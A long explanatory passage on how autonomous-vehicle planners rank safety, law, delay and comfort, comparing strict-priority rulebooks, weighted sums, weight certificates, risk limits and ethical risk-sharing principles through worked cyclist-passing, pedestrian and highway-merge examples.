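A rulebook adds priorities to the scores. For any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may have equal rank, or the developer may leave them unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable area has the same rank as respecting the lane direction, and property safety and animal safety are unranked relative to each other.

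The priorities among rules produce a ranking of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, some higher-priority rule exists on which x does better. In symbols:

x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

For x to be at least as good as y, every rule on which x does worse must be outranked by a rule on which x does better. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. Researchers still use the same definitions of a rule and a rulebook seven years later, for instance in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026).

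In the cyclist example, the car can follow the cyclist (20 seconds of delay), pass wide (2 seconds of delay and 15 metres over the line) or pass narrowly (2 seconds of delay and 0.6 metres too little clearance).

Suppose the developer ranks clearance first, then the line, then delay. Following is at least as good as passing wide, because it does worse only on delay and does better on the line, which ranks higher. Passing wide is not as good as following, because it does worse on the line and only ties on clearance, the only higher rule. Following is therefore strictly better. The narrow pass does worst on clearance, the top-ranked rule, so it comes last and the car follows.

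If the developer ranks avoiding delay above not crossing the line, the 18 seconds lost by following outweigh the 15 metres driven over the line, so the car passes wide.

The developer could also declare only that clearance comes first and leave the line and delay unranked. Then neither following nor passing wide is at least as good as the other, because following causes more delay, passing wide crosses the line, and neither rule outranks the other. Both are still strictly better than the narrow pass, because clearance outranks both other rules. The declaration therefore rules out only the narrow pass, and readers can see that it leaves open whether saving 18 seconds justifies driving 15 metres over a solid line.

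There are six ways to rank all three rules one above another, and each action comes first under two of them.

| Priority order | Best action |
|---|---|
| clearance, line, delay | follow |
| line, clearance, delay | follow |
| clearance, delay, line | pass wide |
| delay, clearance, line | pass wide |
| line, delay, clearance | pass narrowly |
| delay, line, clearance | pass narrowly |

In this example the car always gives up whatever ranks last, because each action does badly on just one rule.

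Censi and colleagues prove that the resulting order of outcomes never contains cycles, which majority voting can produce. They also prove that two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule. If the developer ranks all the rules one above another, the result is a strict priority order.

Wongpiromsarn adds a property that helps with explanations. Any path that would have done better than the chosen one on some rule would have done worse on another rule that doesn't rank lower. So if a passenger complains about the 20 seconds behind the cyclist, the answer can always name a rule on which each alternative would have done worse. The wide pass would have crossed the line, and the narrow pass would have left the cyclist too little room.

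### A ranking that puts fault above harm

One of nuTonomy's tests shows that a small change in a rulebook can reveal a lot about values. Censi and colleagues made the planner of a research car register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With its braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, it needed nearly 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a crash. The violation score was the car's expected speed at impact.

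With a single rule for all collisions, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by someone else. The planner now kept the car in its lane, where it would collide at a higher speed with the vehicle driving against traffic.

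The second rulebook accepts a harder crash to avoid one for which the car is to blame. A developer might want this to limit its liability, or because it thinks it wrong to swerve into a driver who is not at fault, which is a respectable moral view. Both motives produce the same order of rules, so the developer has to state its reason as well as the order.

### Completing a rulebook

A legislature could publish a short rulebook and let each manufacturer complete it. This is safe only if the additions can't undo what the legislature decided. Censi and colleagues prove that the following operations keep every strict preference between outcomes:

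- Priority refinement ranks two rules that were unranked. If a manufacturer puts the line above delay, the car follows, and if it puts delay above the line, the car passes wide. The narrow pass comes last either way.
- Aggregation replaces two rules of equal rank with one score that rises whenever either of the old scores rises, such as a weighted sum. If each metre over the line and each second of delay scores one point, following gets 20 and the wide pass 17, so the car passes wide. Clearance still comes first.
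- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the others. A comfort rule at the bottom can separate two paths that used to tie, but it can't reverse any existing preference.

Ranking the line and delay equally does not by itself settle more between them than leaving them unranked, but it permits the manufacturer to combine them. Chang and colleagues give the uncontroversial example of the gaps to vehicles on the left and right, which deserve equal rank in most situations.

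Adding a rule anywhere but at the bottom of a rulebook can reverse or remove earlier preferences, even if all the earlier rules remain. If clearance is the only rule, a wide pass around a cyclist is better than a narrow one. If the manufacturer then adds the line rule above clearance, the narrow pass becomes better, because only the wide pass crosses the line. If the manufacturer adds the line rule without ranking it against clearance, neither pass is better than the other.

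If a public rulebook puts clearance at the top, a cyclists' association can thus count on the narrow pass ranking last in every permitted completion. This guarantee assumes that the scores stay the same. If a manufacturer redefined the safe gap as 0.9 metres, its cars could pass narrowly without contradicting the theorem.

NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. They thought that regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, at a national or global level and after public discussion. They thought manufacturers could treat the other priorities as implementation details.

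Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* similarly calls for an agreed set of ranked principles, within which each manufacturer's driving style could vary. On the same web page, Aptiv claims that no other approach prioritizes rules as rigorously, but offers no comparison to support this. The 2019 paper made the format of nuTonomy's ranking public, but not the ranking itself. It uses simplified examples and states that it does not give the precise specification used in the company's cars.

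Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that a rulebook can produce several solutions that its rules don't rank against each other, so something else has to select one. If an incomplete rulebook leaves several paths and the program takes the first in its list, the order of that list becomes part of the ranking the car acts on.

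The 2021 paper that uses scores from 0 to 1 avoids the problem by requiring every pair of rules to be comparable. A developer who prefers to leave some pairs unranked at first can publish two versions, one with the priorities meant to bind everyone and one with the completed order used in the car. A diagram shows the difference better than a list. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws a rulebook as a graph with an arrow from each lower rule to a higher one, so a reader can see where arrows are missing.

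### The same decision with weights

Many planners instead multiply each violation by a weight, add up the results, and pick the action with the lowest total. The next table shows four settings for the cyclist example. In all four, each second of delay adds 1 to the total.

| Per metre of missing clearance | Per metre over the line | Follow | Pass wide | Pass narrowly | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
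| 20 | 1 | 20 | 17 | 14 | pass narrowly |
| 27 | 1 | 20 | 17 | 18.2 | pass wide |
| 27 | 1.3 | 20 | 21.5 | 18.2 | pass narrowly |
| 31 | 1.3 | 20 | 21.5 | 20.6 | follow |

Clearance has by far the largest weight in every row. A developer could truthfully say "safety weighs most" about all four cars, although two of them squeeze past the cyclist. In the top row, 0.6 metres of missing clearance adds a penalty of only 12 points, less than the 15 points for crossing the line.

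The claim has no fixed meaning because it depends on the units. A penalty of 20 per metre is the same as 0.2 per centimetre. If the developer measures clearance in centimetres, safety has the smallest of the three weights, but the car drives exactly as before.

Exchange rates are more informative than the weights alone because a cyclist can understand them and object to them. With weights of 20 per metre of clearance and 1 per second, the car will pass the cyclist 5 centimetres closer for each second it saves. If the clearance weight is 27 per metre, it will pass 3.7 centimetres closer.

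At 20 points per metre, losing the entire 1.5-metre gap carries a 30-point penalty, the same as half a minute of delay. If nothing else in the formula penalized a collision, the car would brush against the cyclist to avoid 31 seconds of extra delay. Real planners normally penalize collisions separately, but the size of that penalty needs the same scrutiny.

The weights also interact in ways that are hard to foresee. Only the penalty for crossing the line rises between the second and third rows, presumably because the developer wanted a more law-abiding car. The car does become more law-abiding, but it now passes the cyclist with 60 centimetres too little room. Raising the clearance weight doesn't always help either. With the line penalty at 1 per metre, the car passes wide at any clearance weight above 25, because following and passing wide leave the cyclist equally safe by this measure.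 To make the car follow, the developer has to raise the line penalty above 1.2.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity in a simulation. A car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide, the speed limit is 30 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

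The researchers scored each path from three points of view. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough distance and doesn't want a car close behind for long. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured overtaking with the large gap, and giving the policymaker much more weight favoured staying behind. Where two paths scored almost equally, a small shift in the weights changed which one the car took.

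The change is abrupt partly because the planner has only four paths to choose from. A planner that could vary the gap continuously might adjust it little by little, but it would still have to jump between following and passing, because there is no option in between. So a developer who adjusts a weight slightly after a test drive can't assume that the car's behaviour will change only slightly.

The experiment also shows that equal weights are not neutral. Suryana and colleagues chose formulas that lower a score by about 18 percent for the first metre over the centreline, the first second of following beyond the driver's patience, or the first metre by which the car is too close to the cyclist. The formulas therefore treat the three as about equally bad before anyone has set a weight. The researchers acknowledge that equal weighting is a limitation, and that a police officer might see crossing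 the line as a yes-or-no matter.

They also multiply each total by a "balance" factor, which shrinks as the weights become more unequal, to keep anyone's interests from being ignored. But for any set of weights, the factor is the same for all four paths, so it can't change which comes first. If one person has no weight at all, the factor reduces every total to zero.

### What strict priority gives up

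Strict priority avoids the trouble with units, since a gap of 0.9 metres is smaller than one of 1.5 metres in any unit. It also prevents small advantages from adding up to outweigh a large harm. People can predict what the car will do from the scores and the priority order, without arithmetic.

The drawback is that a lower rule has no influence unless all higher rules tie. Suppose the cyclist rides up a mountain road for 20 minutes. A car that ranks staying within the line above avoiding delay will follow for all 20 minutes, even if it could pass by putting one wheel a centimetre over the line. The car in the last row of the weights table would cross as soon as the penalty for following exceeded the penalty for passing. Most people would probably want the car to cross at some point, as did several of the specialists who discussed a similar case.

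When clearance ranks first, the car crosses the line to widen a gap from 1.49 metres to 1.5, as it did with yes-or-no norms.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, measured the trade-offs of strict priority in simulated traffic. They work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and tested only research prototypes. They compared a planner that ranked safety above law and law above comfort with an older planner that did not separate these levels. In seven of 16 scenarios, the older planner typically let the car's outline overlap another vehicle's, and strict priority eliminated the overlap in six of those. Judged by the priority order, the strict planner did better in 12 of the 16 scenarios. However, comfort violations rose by a median of 596 percent. This follows from ranking comfort last, but a company that declares such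 a ranking should expect passengers to notice the discomfort.

A threshold can soften strict priority without giving it up. Wongpiromsarn's version counts only the part of a violation that exceeds an allowance γ:

new score = max(old score − γ, 0)

Wongpiromsarn applies the formula to estimates of risk, but it also works when the outcome is certain. With an allowance of 5 centimetres, gaps of 1.49 and 1.5 metres both score zero, so the car stays in its lane. All sufficiently safe paths tie, and the car uses the lower-ranked rules to choose between them.

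It may seem simpler to treat any two gaps as equal if they differ by no more than 5 centimetres. That can make the preferences go round in a circle. Suppose clearance ranks above delay and the car has three paths:

| Path | Clearance shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 20 s |
| B | 4 cm | 10 s |
| C | 8 cm | 2 s |

A and B count as equally safe, so B is better because it is faster. B and C also count as equally safe, so C is better than B because it is faster still. But A and C differ by 8 centimetres, so A counts as safer and is better than C, which makes the ranking circular. With the allowance, the shortfalls of A, B and C become 0, 0 and 3 centimetres, so B comes first and the ranking is no longer circular.

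Thresholds can also produce compromises that a weighted sum never picks, a limitation that Halder and colleagues mention. In the cyclist example, suppose the car can also wait for a better place to pass, which delays it by 10 seconds and has it drive over the line for 10 metres, with full clearance. This option has a lower weighted sum than following only if the penalty for the line is below 1 per metre, and a lower one than passing wide at once only if the penalty is above 1.6, so no weight selects it. A developer who thinks that cars should wait up to 10 seconds, but no longer, can give avoiding delay beyond 10 seconds priority over staying off the line. This rules out following, and the car waits to pass because that involves less driving over the line than passing wide at once.

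A developer can therefore combine strict priority with weights by putting a few safety rules at the top, each with a published allowance, and trading the remaining aims against each other at published rates. The car would then never leave the cyclist a dangerously small gap to save time, but it would cross an empty lane to avoid a long enough delay. This combination is easier to defend than either method alone, although people can still argue about every allowance and rate.

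### When weights reproduce a strict order

Developers also use weights because a weighted sum is quick to compute. To follow a strict order exactly, a planner first finds the paths with the smallest violation at the top level. Among those, it finds the paths with the smallest violation at the next level, and so on, and then it optimizes performance, such as keeping to the desired speed. With three levels, this takes four calculations in a row, while a weighted sum takes only one. A car may have to plan ten or more times a second, so engineers often declare a strict order and approximate it with weights that are far apart, such as 100 for safety, 10 for law and 1 for comfort.

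When a car can only keep or break each rule, there are always weights that reproduce the rules' order of priority. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks a path that satisfies every rule first, a path that breaks only the lowest rule second, and so on. With three rules, penalties of 4, 2 and 1 give this order, because breaking the top rule carries a larger penalty than breaking both of the others. Each rule added at the top needs double the highest penalty so far.

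Strict priorities are harder to express as weights when violations are measured by degree. Suppose each second of delay has a weight of 1. For one centimetre of clearance to outweigh 18 seconds of delay, clearance needs a weight above 1,800 per metre, and for one millimetre to do so, it needs a weight above 18,000. Since differences in clearance can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is large enough for all of them. Halder and colleagues note that, in general, no formula can turn a strict order over such scores into a single number.

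They get round this by rounding each score to steps and packing the results into one number. The idea also works with decimal digits. For example, clearance, in tenths of a metre, can take the first two digits, the line the next two and delay the last two. Following then becomes 00 00 20, the wide pass 00 15 02 and the narrow pass 06 00 02. Read as ordinary numbers, these are 20, 1,502 and 60,002. Following has the smallest number, and the strict order also puts it first. The method treats differences within one step as ties, so the size of the steps is another value judgement to publish.

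A car only has to pick the right one of the paths it has at the moment, though, not rank every conceivable outcome, and for that finite weights may be enough. Hajieghrary and colleagues worked out when they are. A set of weights reproduces the strict order's choice if the path it chooses also has the lowest weighted total of all available paths. In the cyclist example, under the strict order of clearance, line and delay, the car follows the cyclist. With delay weighted at 1 per second, following has the lowest total exactly when the line is weighted at more than 1.2 per metre and clearance at more than 30. Hajieghrary and colleagues use the term "weight certificate" for a proof that a set of weights lies inside such a region.

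A rule's weight must be large enough to outweigh what the car gains by breaking the rule, and the rule of thumb that weights should be far apart doesn't ensure this. With weights of 1,000 for clearance and 1 for the line, the car still passes wide because the penalty for the line is too low compared with the time saved. Hajieghrary and colleagues found the same fault in two kinds of scenario, where comfort needed a weight of about 89 but the usual setting gave it 10.

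They looked for certified weights in 14 kinds of scenario and found them in 11. In nine of those, the weights at the centre of the certified region were nearly equal for safety, law and comfort. This doesn't mean that equal weights are generally right, because in three of the nine they were just the midpoint of the range searched, and the margin around them reached the edges of that range, so very many other weights would have worked. In two other kinds of scenario, safety needed to weigh far more than the rest, 168 times as much in one and 1,503 times in the other.

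Many planners square each violation, so small breaches add very little to the total penalty. Suppose that each metre the car takes from the cyclist's gap is worth 10 points in saved time. With a linear penalty of more than 10 points per metre, the car takes nothing. With a squared penalty of w points per square metre, the total is lowest when the car takes 5/w metres, which is 5 centimetres at a weight of 100 and 5 millimetres at 1,000. The breach shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that, whenever the car would otherwise gain by breaking a rule, no finite weight on a squared penalty enforces the rule exactly.

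Even valid certificates expired almost at once. In each of the 14 kinds of scenario, no single set of weights worked at every moment the researchers sampled. When they examined one drive every tenth of a second, the typical certificate had expired by the next check, and the longest lasted 0.3 seconds.

The cyclist example suggests why. Clearance at 31 and the line at 1.3 make the car follow when following costs 20 seconds. If the cyclist slows down and the cost rises to 25 seconds, following scores 25, the wide pass 21.5 and the narrow pass 20.6. The car now squeezes past, although its developer declared that clearance comes first and nobody changed a weight. (A lapsed certificate need not have such serious effects. It means only that the weights no longer guarantee exactly the same path.)

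The researchers also tried a compromise that uses the weighted sum by default and switches to the exact calculation when the pattern of broken rules changes. That change signaled only 55 percent of the lapses they could check. A typical planning step took 1.14 seconds with certified weights, 6.10 with the switch and 10.85 with the exact method. All three are far too slow for a real car, which has about a tenth of a second per step, but the prototypes were not built for speed.

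Certified weights brought the car closer to the strict order in one respect, since 46 percent of its legal violations matched those of the exact planner, compared with 23 percent under the usual widely spaced weights. They were not clearly better when judged by the priority order as a whole, with five wins, two ties and four losses.

Unexpectedly, the planner with the switch did better than the exact planner in nine of 11 scenarios, even when judged by the order that the exact planner follows. The researchers call this result exploratory because it doesn't pass their stricter test for multiple comparisons. It may have occurred because the exact planner makes the best choice at each step without accounting for where this leaves the car later. For example, it might keep a perfect gap now but end up boxed in ten seconds later. A developer who declares a strict order should therefore specify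 whether it applies to each planning step or to the whole drive.

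## Comparing actions whose consequences are uncertain

A rulebook compares outcomes, but a car has to choose between actions without being sure how any of them will turn out. If it pulls out to pass a cyclist, it will probably get past without trouble, but the cyclist may swerve or another car may appear round a bend. Because each action has several possible outcomes with different probabilities, a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine which action is better.

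A developer might prefer passing a cyclist safely to following safely and arriving 18 seconds later, and prefer either to injuring the cyclist. Passing nearly always leads to the first outcome and very rarely to the last, while following nearly always leads to the second. Two people can agree on this ranking and still choose different actions, because it doesn't determine how unlikely an injury must be before saving 18 seconds justifies the risk.

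### Tiny differences in risk

If the car applied strict priority to probabilities, it would choose almost entirely by risk of injury. It would compare the chances of injury first and consider the delay only if they were equal, but two estimates of risk are almost never exactly equal. If following has a 1.0000 in ten million chance of injuring someone and passing has a 1.0001 in ten million chance, the car follows, even for 20 minutes, to avoid one injury in 100 billion passes. Most pairs of paths differ by at least that much, so the developer's declared rules about law, time and comfort would hardly ever affect the choice.

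Treating small differences as ties seems a natural remedy, but it can make the preferences circular, as it did with gaps. Here are three ways to deal with the cyclist, with invented figures:

| Action | Injury risk, per ten million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 1.0 | 20 s |
| Wait, then pass | 1.8 | 10 s |
| Pass at once | 2.6 | 2 s |

If the car ignores differences in risk of up to 1.0 in ten million, it treats following and waiting as equally safe and prefers waiting because it is faster. For the same reason, it prefers passing at once to waiting. But passing at once is riskier than following by 1.6 in ten million, which exceeds the tolerance, so the car prefers following to passing at once.

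A planner that compares two candidate paths at a time and keeps the winner would still pick one, but its choice, and therefore the cyclist's risk, would depend on the order in which a programmer happened to list the paths. If the planner first compares following with waiting, it ends up passing at once. If it first compares waiting with passing at once, it ends up following.

A fixed limit removes the circle, as the allowance did for gaps, because each action's score then depends only on its own risk and not on the action it is compared with. If the limit is 2.0 in ten million, only risk above the limit counts as a violation, so following and waiting both score zero and passing at once scores 0.6. The car waits and then passes, because that is the faster of the two actions within the limit.

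The limit is a value judgement, and in this example it alone determines what the car does. With any limit below 1.8 the car follows, and with a limit of 2.6 or more it passes at once. A fleet that passed cyclists a million times a day at a risk of 2.0 in ten million would injure someone every five days on average. A developer who declares only "safety before time" leaves out the limit, which is the number cyclists would most want to know.

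The drawback of a fixed limit is that the car ignores differences in risk below it. The car would choose a path with a risk of 1.9 over one with a risk of 0.1 to save one second. A developer who finds that unacceptable can have the car trade risk below the limit against time at a published rate.

### Rulebooks with a risk limit

Wongpiromsarn builds fixed limits into rulebooks. An ordinary rulebook can judge a drive only afterwards, once it is clear how everyone moved. To plan ahead, the developer gives each rule a limit and a risk measure, which is a formula that condenses all the possible violation scores and their probabilities into one number. Only the part of that number above the limit counts, and the car compares these excesses using the rulebook's usual priorities. The developer can choose among several measures:

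- The expected value is the average violation, weighted by probability.
- The worst case is the largest violation that could happen.
- The value at risk is the level that the violation stays at or below with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent.
- The conditional value at risk is the average violation in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent.

Different rules can use different measures. Each path still gets one score per rule, so the proof for ordinary rulebooks applies and the resulting order has no cycles.

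A consistent order can still depend heavily on the measure. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 metres per second on a two-lane road, with a group of pedestrians walking on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. The chance that one of them steps into the road is 0.1 percent if the car doesn't slow down, 1 percent if it slows gently and 2 percent if it brakes hard, because slowing looks like giving way. The violation score for hitting a pedestrian is the square of the impact speed.

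| Path | Chance that someone steps out | Expected value | Average of worst 1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By expected value, slowing gently is nearly eight times as risky as holding speed, because a pedestrian is ten times as likely to step out if the car slows. By the worst case, slowing is safer, because the car would hit the pedestrian a little more slowly. The ranking by conditional value at risk depends on the cutoff. Slowing does worse over the worst 1 percent of cases but better over the worst 0.1 percent, where it scores 175 against 225 for holding speed. The value at risk at 99.9 percent is zero for holding speed, and would be zero at any speed, because it excludes the worst 0.1 percent of cases.

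The rulebook in this example puts avoiding pedestrians first and staying in the lane second. Traffic flow and comfort come below both and are unranked relative to each other. Under this one order, each of the four paths can come first:

| Measure for collisions | Limit on the collision score | Limit on leaving the lane | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99.9% | 0 | 0 | hold speed |
| Worst case | 200 | 0 | slow gently |
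| Worst case | 0 | 0 | brake to a stop |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 m | move over |

If a company published only the order of its rules, outsiders could not tell whether its cars would brake for the pedestrians or drive on. They would learn much more from the measures and limits. For instance, a limit of 200 means the developer accepts hitting a pedestrian at 51 km/h in the worst case, which few companies would want to publish.

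Once a developer has the measures and limits, they can answer complaints about the car's choice as they would with an ordinary rulebook, by naming a rule on which the alternative could have turned out worse. For example, a car that slows gently delays traffic more than one that keeps its speed, but does less harm if someone trips and falls into the road.

Moving over seems to carry almost no penalty here because the rulebook has no rule about hitting oncoming traffic. The example is based on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and collided with an oncoming car. Adding the missing rule could change the ranking more than any adjustment to the limits.

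The probabilities need the same scrutiny, because a developer could keep every declared limit and still change how the car behaves by revising an estimate. For example, if the chance that someone steps out unprompted were estimated at 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, holding speed would fail the 99.9 percent test. A declaration should therefore include the source of the estimates.

### A merge between drivers who may not react

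*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, also by Wongpiromsarn, turns these definitions into a planning method. Like other planners that follow a strict order, the program applies the rules from highest to lowest priority, but it retains every manoeuvre that is within a rule's limit and looks for the smallest excess only if no manoeuvre is. It can't test every manoeuvre, so it divides them into groups and tests one from each. It uses a bound on how quickly risk can change between similar manoeuvres to discard groups that can't contain the best choice. When time runs out, it returns the best manoeuvre it has found, with a guarantee of how far from the best it can be at each level. In a test problem with a known answer, a plain grid search found comparably good solutions but couldn't provide such a guarantee.

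The more realistic test is a simulated highway merge. The car has five seconds to move into a gap between two vehicles, and all three start at about 15 metres per second. The program simulates 200 ways the other two drivers might behave. The driver behind has a 45 percent chance of reacting promptly, a 25 percent chance of reacting late, a 20 percent chance of reacting weakly and a 10 percent chance of not reacting.

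| Rule, highest priority first | Cases averaged | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Don't overlap with another vehicle | worst 5% | 1.5 cm |
| Don't make the driver behind brake | worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² |
| Keep a three-second gap | worst 10% | 2 s too short |
| Accelerate and steer comfortably | none, as the car controls this | 0 |

The program started from a smooth merge that ignored the other vehicles. That merge exceeded the braking limit by 0.28 metres per second squared and the comfort limit by 0.6. The merge it returned stayed within the first three limits and exceeded the comfort limit by 0.40. The search took about 50 milliseconds, fast enough for a car that plans 20 times a second, but that figure excludes the time needed to estimate the risks, which the program looked up about 370 times. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice. That would make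 the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

The values in this experiment are expressed in numbers that anyone can read, and those numbers change what the rules mean. The third rule requires a three-second gap, but its limit allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of cases, which leaves one second. The collision limit of 1.5 centimetres applies to the average of the worst ten merges out of 200, so a manoeuvre would pass if one of the ten ended in a 15-centimetre overlap, which is a crash, and the other nine were clean. These settings are experimental, but a company using similar ones could truthfully announce that its cars put avoiding collisions first.

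Two hundred simulations are also too few to expose rare dangers. A hazard with a one-in-a-thousand chance would not appear in any of the 200 about 82 percent of the time. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee assumes the risk estimates are correct, so it doesn't cover this problem. The guarantee also relies on the bound on how quickly risk can change, which Wongpiromsarn estimated from samples and then enlarged as a precaution.

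### Three ways to share risk

A limit on the total risk leaves open who bears it. If a car passes a cyclist more closely to stay clear of oncoming traffic, it shifts risk from its passengers to the cyclist, and the total may hardly change. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Geisslinger and co-authors, describes a planner that takes the distribution into account through three principles:

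- The Bayes principle favours the lowest overall risk. The planner adds up the risks of all the road users it has detected and divides by their number.
- The equality principle favours small differences between people's risks.
- The maximin principle, which goes back to John Rawls, favours the path on which the greatest possible harm is smallest, however likely that harm is.

The principles can lead to three different choices. The next table uses invented figures. Each person's risk is the chance of a collision, per ten million, multiplied by a harm score between 0 and 1.

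| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 × 0.8 = 4 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 15 × 0.2 = 3 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.2 |

The Bayes principle selects A, equality selects B and maximin selects C. Each principle has a weakness if a car follows it alone. The Bayes principle minimizes total risk, which can leave one person with most of it, as A does to the cyclist. Equality ranks a path on which both people face a risk of 9 above one on which they face risks of 1 and 2. Under maximin, a one-in-a-billion chance of death outweighs a likely broken leg.

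A planner that combines the principles avoids the extremes, but the weights it gives them are then value judgments. If the table's paths are scored by average risk plus w times the difference, the car takes A when w is below 0.25 and B when it is above. Geisslinger and co-authors scale each principle so that its range doesn't depend on the number of road users, because otherwise the balance between the principles would shift on a busier street. Their paper gives a formula for each principle, so a reader can see what the planner measures. To predict what a particular car would do, the reader would also need its developer's weights and the method for turning a collision into a harm score.

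### Claims of different strength

Unlike the three principles, which give everyone the same standing, Ethical Valence Theory lets a car give some people's safety more weight than others'. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it for the car to protect that person. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers' safety against that of people outside.

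The harm to a person is the change in their speed at impact multiplied by a factor for how vulnerable they are. The expected harm of an action a is the average over the states s′ that it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities p:

expected harm(a) = Σ p(s′) × harm(s′)

In the worked example, a car with three passengers is travelling at 54 km/h and must hit an oncoming car, a pedestrian aged 18 or under, or a wall. If it steers at the pedestrian, it has an 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian and a 10 percent chance each of hitting the oncoming car or the wall. In the model, hitting a pedestrian doesn't harm the passengers, but their expected harm is still 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46 because the car might hit the oncoming car or the wall. Their expected harm is 7.02 if the car steers at the oncoming car and 12.64 if it steers at the wall.

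Evans and colleagues test two profiles, each at two speeds. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence, here the pedestrian, unless the risk to the passengers is severe. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. A risk counts as severe if the change in speed exceeds a limit taken from accident research, which is 7.78 metres per second for a frontal collision and 6.94 for a pedestrian.

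| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every option is severe, so the altruistic car reverts to protecting its passengers and the egoistic car to protecting others, the opposite of what the profile names suggest.

The severity limits are as much an ethical choice as the profiles are. An altruistic car drives into the wall if it would hit it at just under 7.78 metres per second (28 km/h), but into the pedestrian if the wall impact would be just over that speed. For vehicle collisions, the limits typically mark a 10 percent chance of serious injury, a convention for classifying accidents that here determines when a young person's claim is overridden.

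The vulnerability factor gives nearly the same harm score to a pedestrian struck at about 51 km/h (15.71) and to passengers who hit a wall at about the same speed (15.80), although the pedestrian has neither a seat belt nor a crumple zone. Evans and colleagues call their way of setting this factor imperfect.

The valences are the most contentious part. The example ranks young pedestrians first and old pedestrians second, followed by young and then old vehicle passengers, with adults aged 18 to 65 last. German law would rule out such a ranking by age, and Evans and colleagues suggest that broad categories of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians, might be acceptable instead. Even a feature that looks harmless can have side effects. If cars chose to hit helmeted motorcyclists because they would suffer less, riders would have a reason not to wear helmets. Evans and colleagues describe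 the work as a "what if" study and the profiles as illustrations. The paper states the ranking, the limits and the profiles, so readers can object to any of them.

In the 2020 version, the theory applies only when every available action breaks a basic duty, such as not endangering anyone's life. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, extend it to ordinary driving. Their planner gives the car a penalty for getting close to another road user and multiplies it by a weight w for the strength of that person's claim relative to the passengers':

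total penalty = penalty for breaking traffic rules + Σ wᵢ × penalty for closeness to person i

A higher weight makes the car slow down or keep further away, so the theory now affects how much room the car gives a cyclist every time it passes one.

The 2023 paper adds a rule based on Rawls for unavoidable collisions. The car must keep to the traffic code and must not endanger bystanders, for instance by driving onto the sidewalk. Within those limits, it minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, as long as nobody else's expected harm exceeds a danger threshold. Geisslinger and co-authors also cite Rawls, but their maximin principle ignores probability. If everyone has an equal claim and there is no threshold, minimising the largest expected harm would select path B in the table of invented risks, while maximin selects path C. A statement that a car follows Rawls is therefore too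 vague to count as a declared ranking.

Evans and colleagues propose setting the ethical weights first, using selected dilemmas and possibly official standards. Developers would then fit the remaining settings, such as those for progress towards the destination, to recorded driving data without letting them cancel the ethical weights. The weights would remain separate numbers that a company could publish. Publishing only a hierarchy would not be enough, because weights of 1.1 and 10 both put the cyclist above the passengers but can lead to very different gaps.

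## Checking that the car follows the declared ranking

A company can publish every rule, weight and risk limit and still sell a car that follows a different ranking. This can happen even to an honest developer, because the ranking sits in one part of the software, while the car's behaviour depends on all of the software and on the sensors and brakes.

### How the declared and operative rankings come apart

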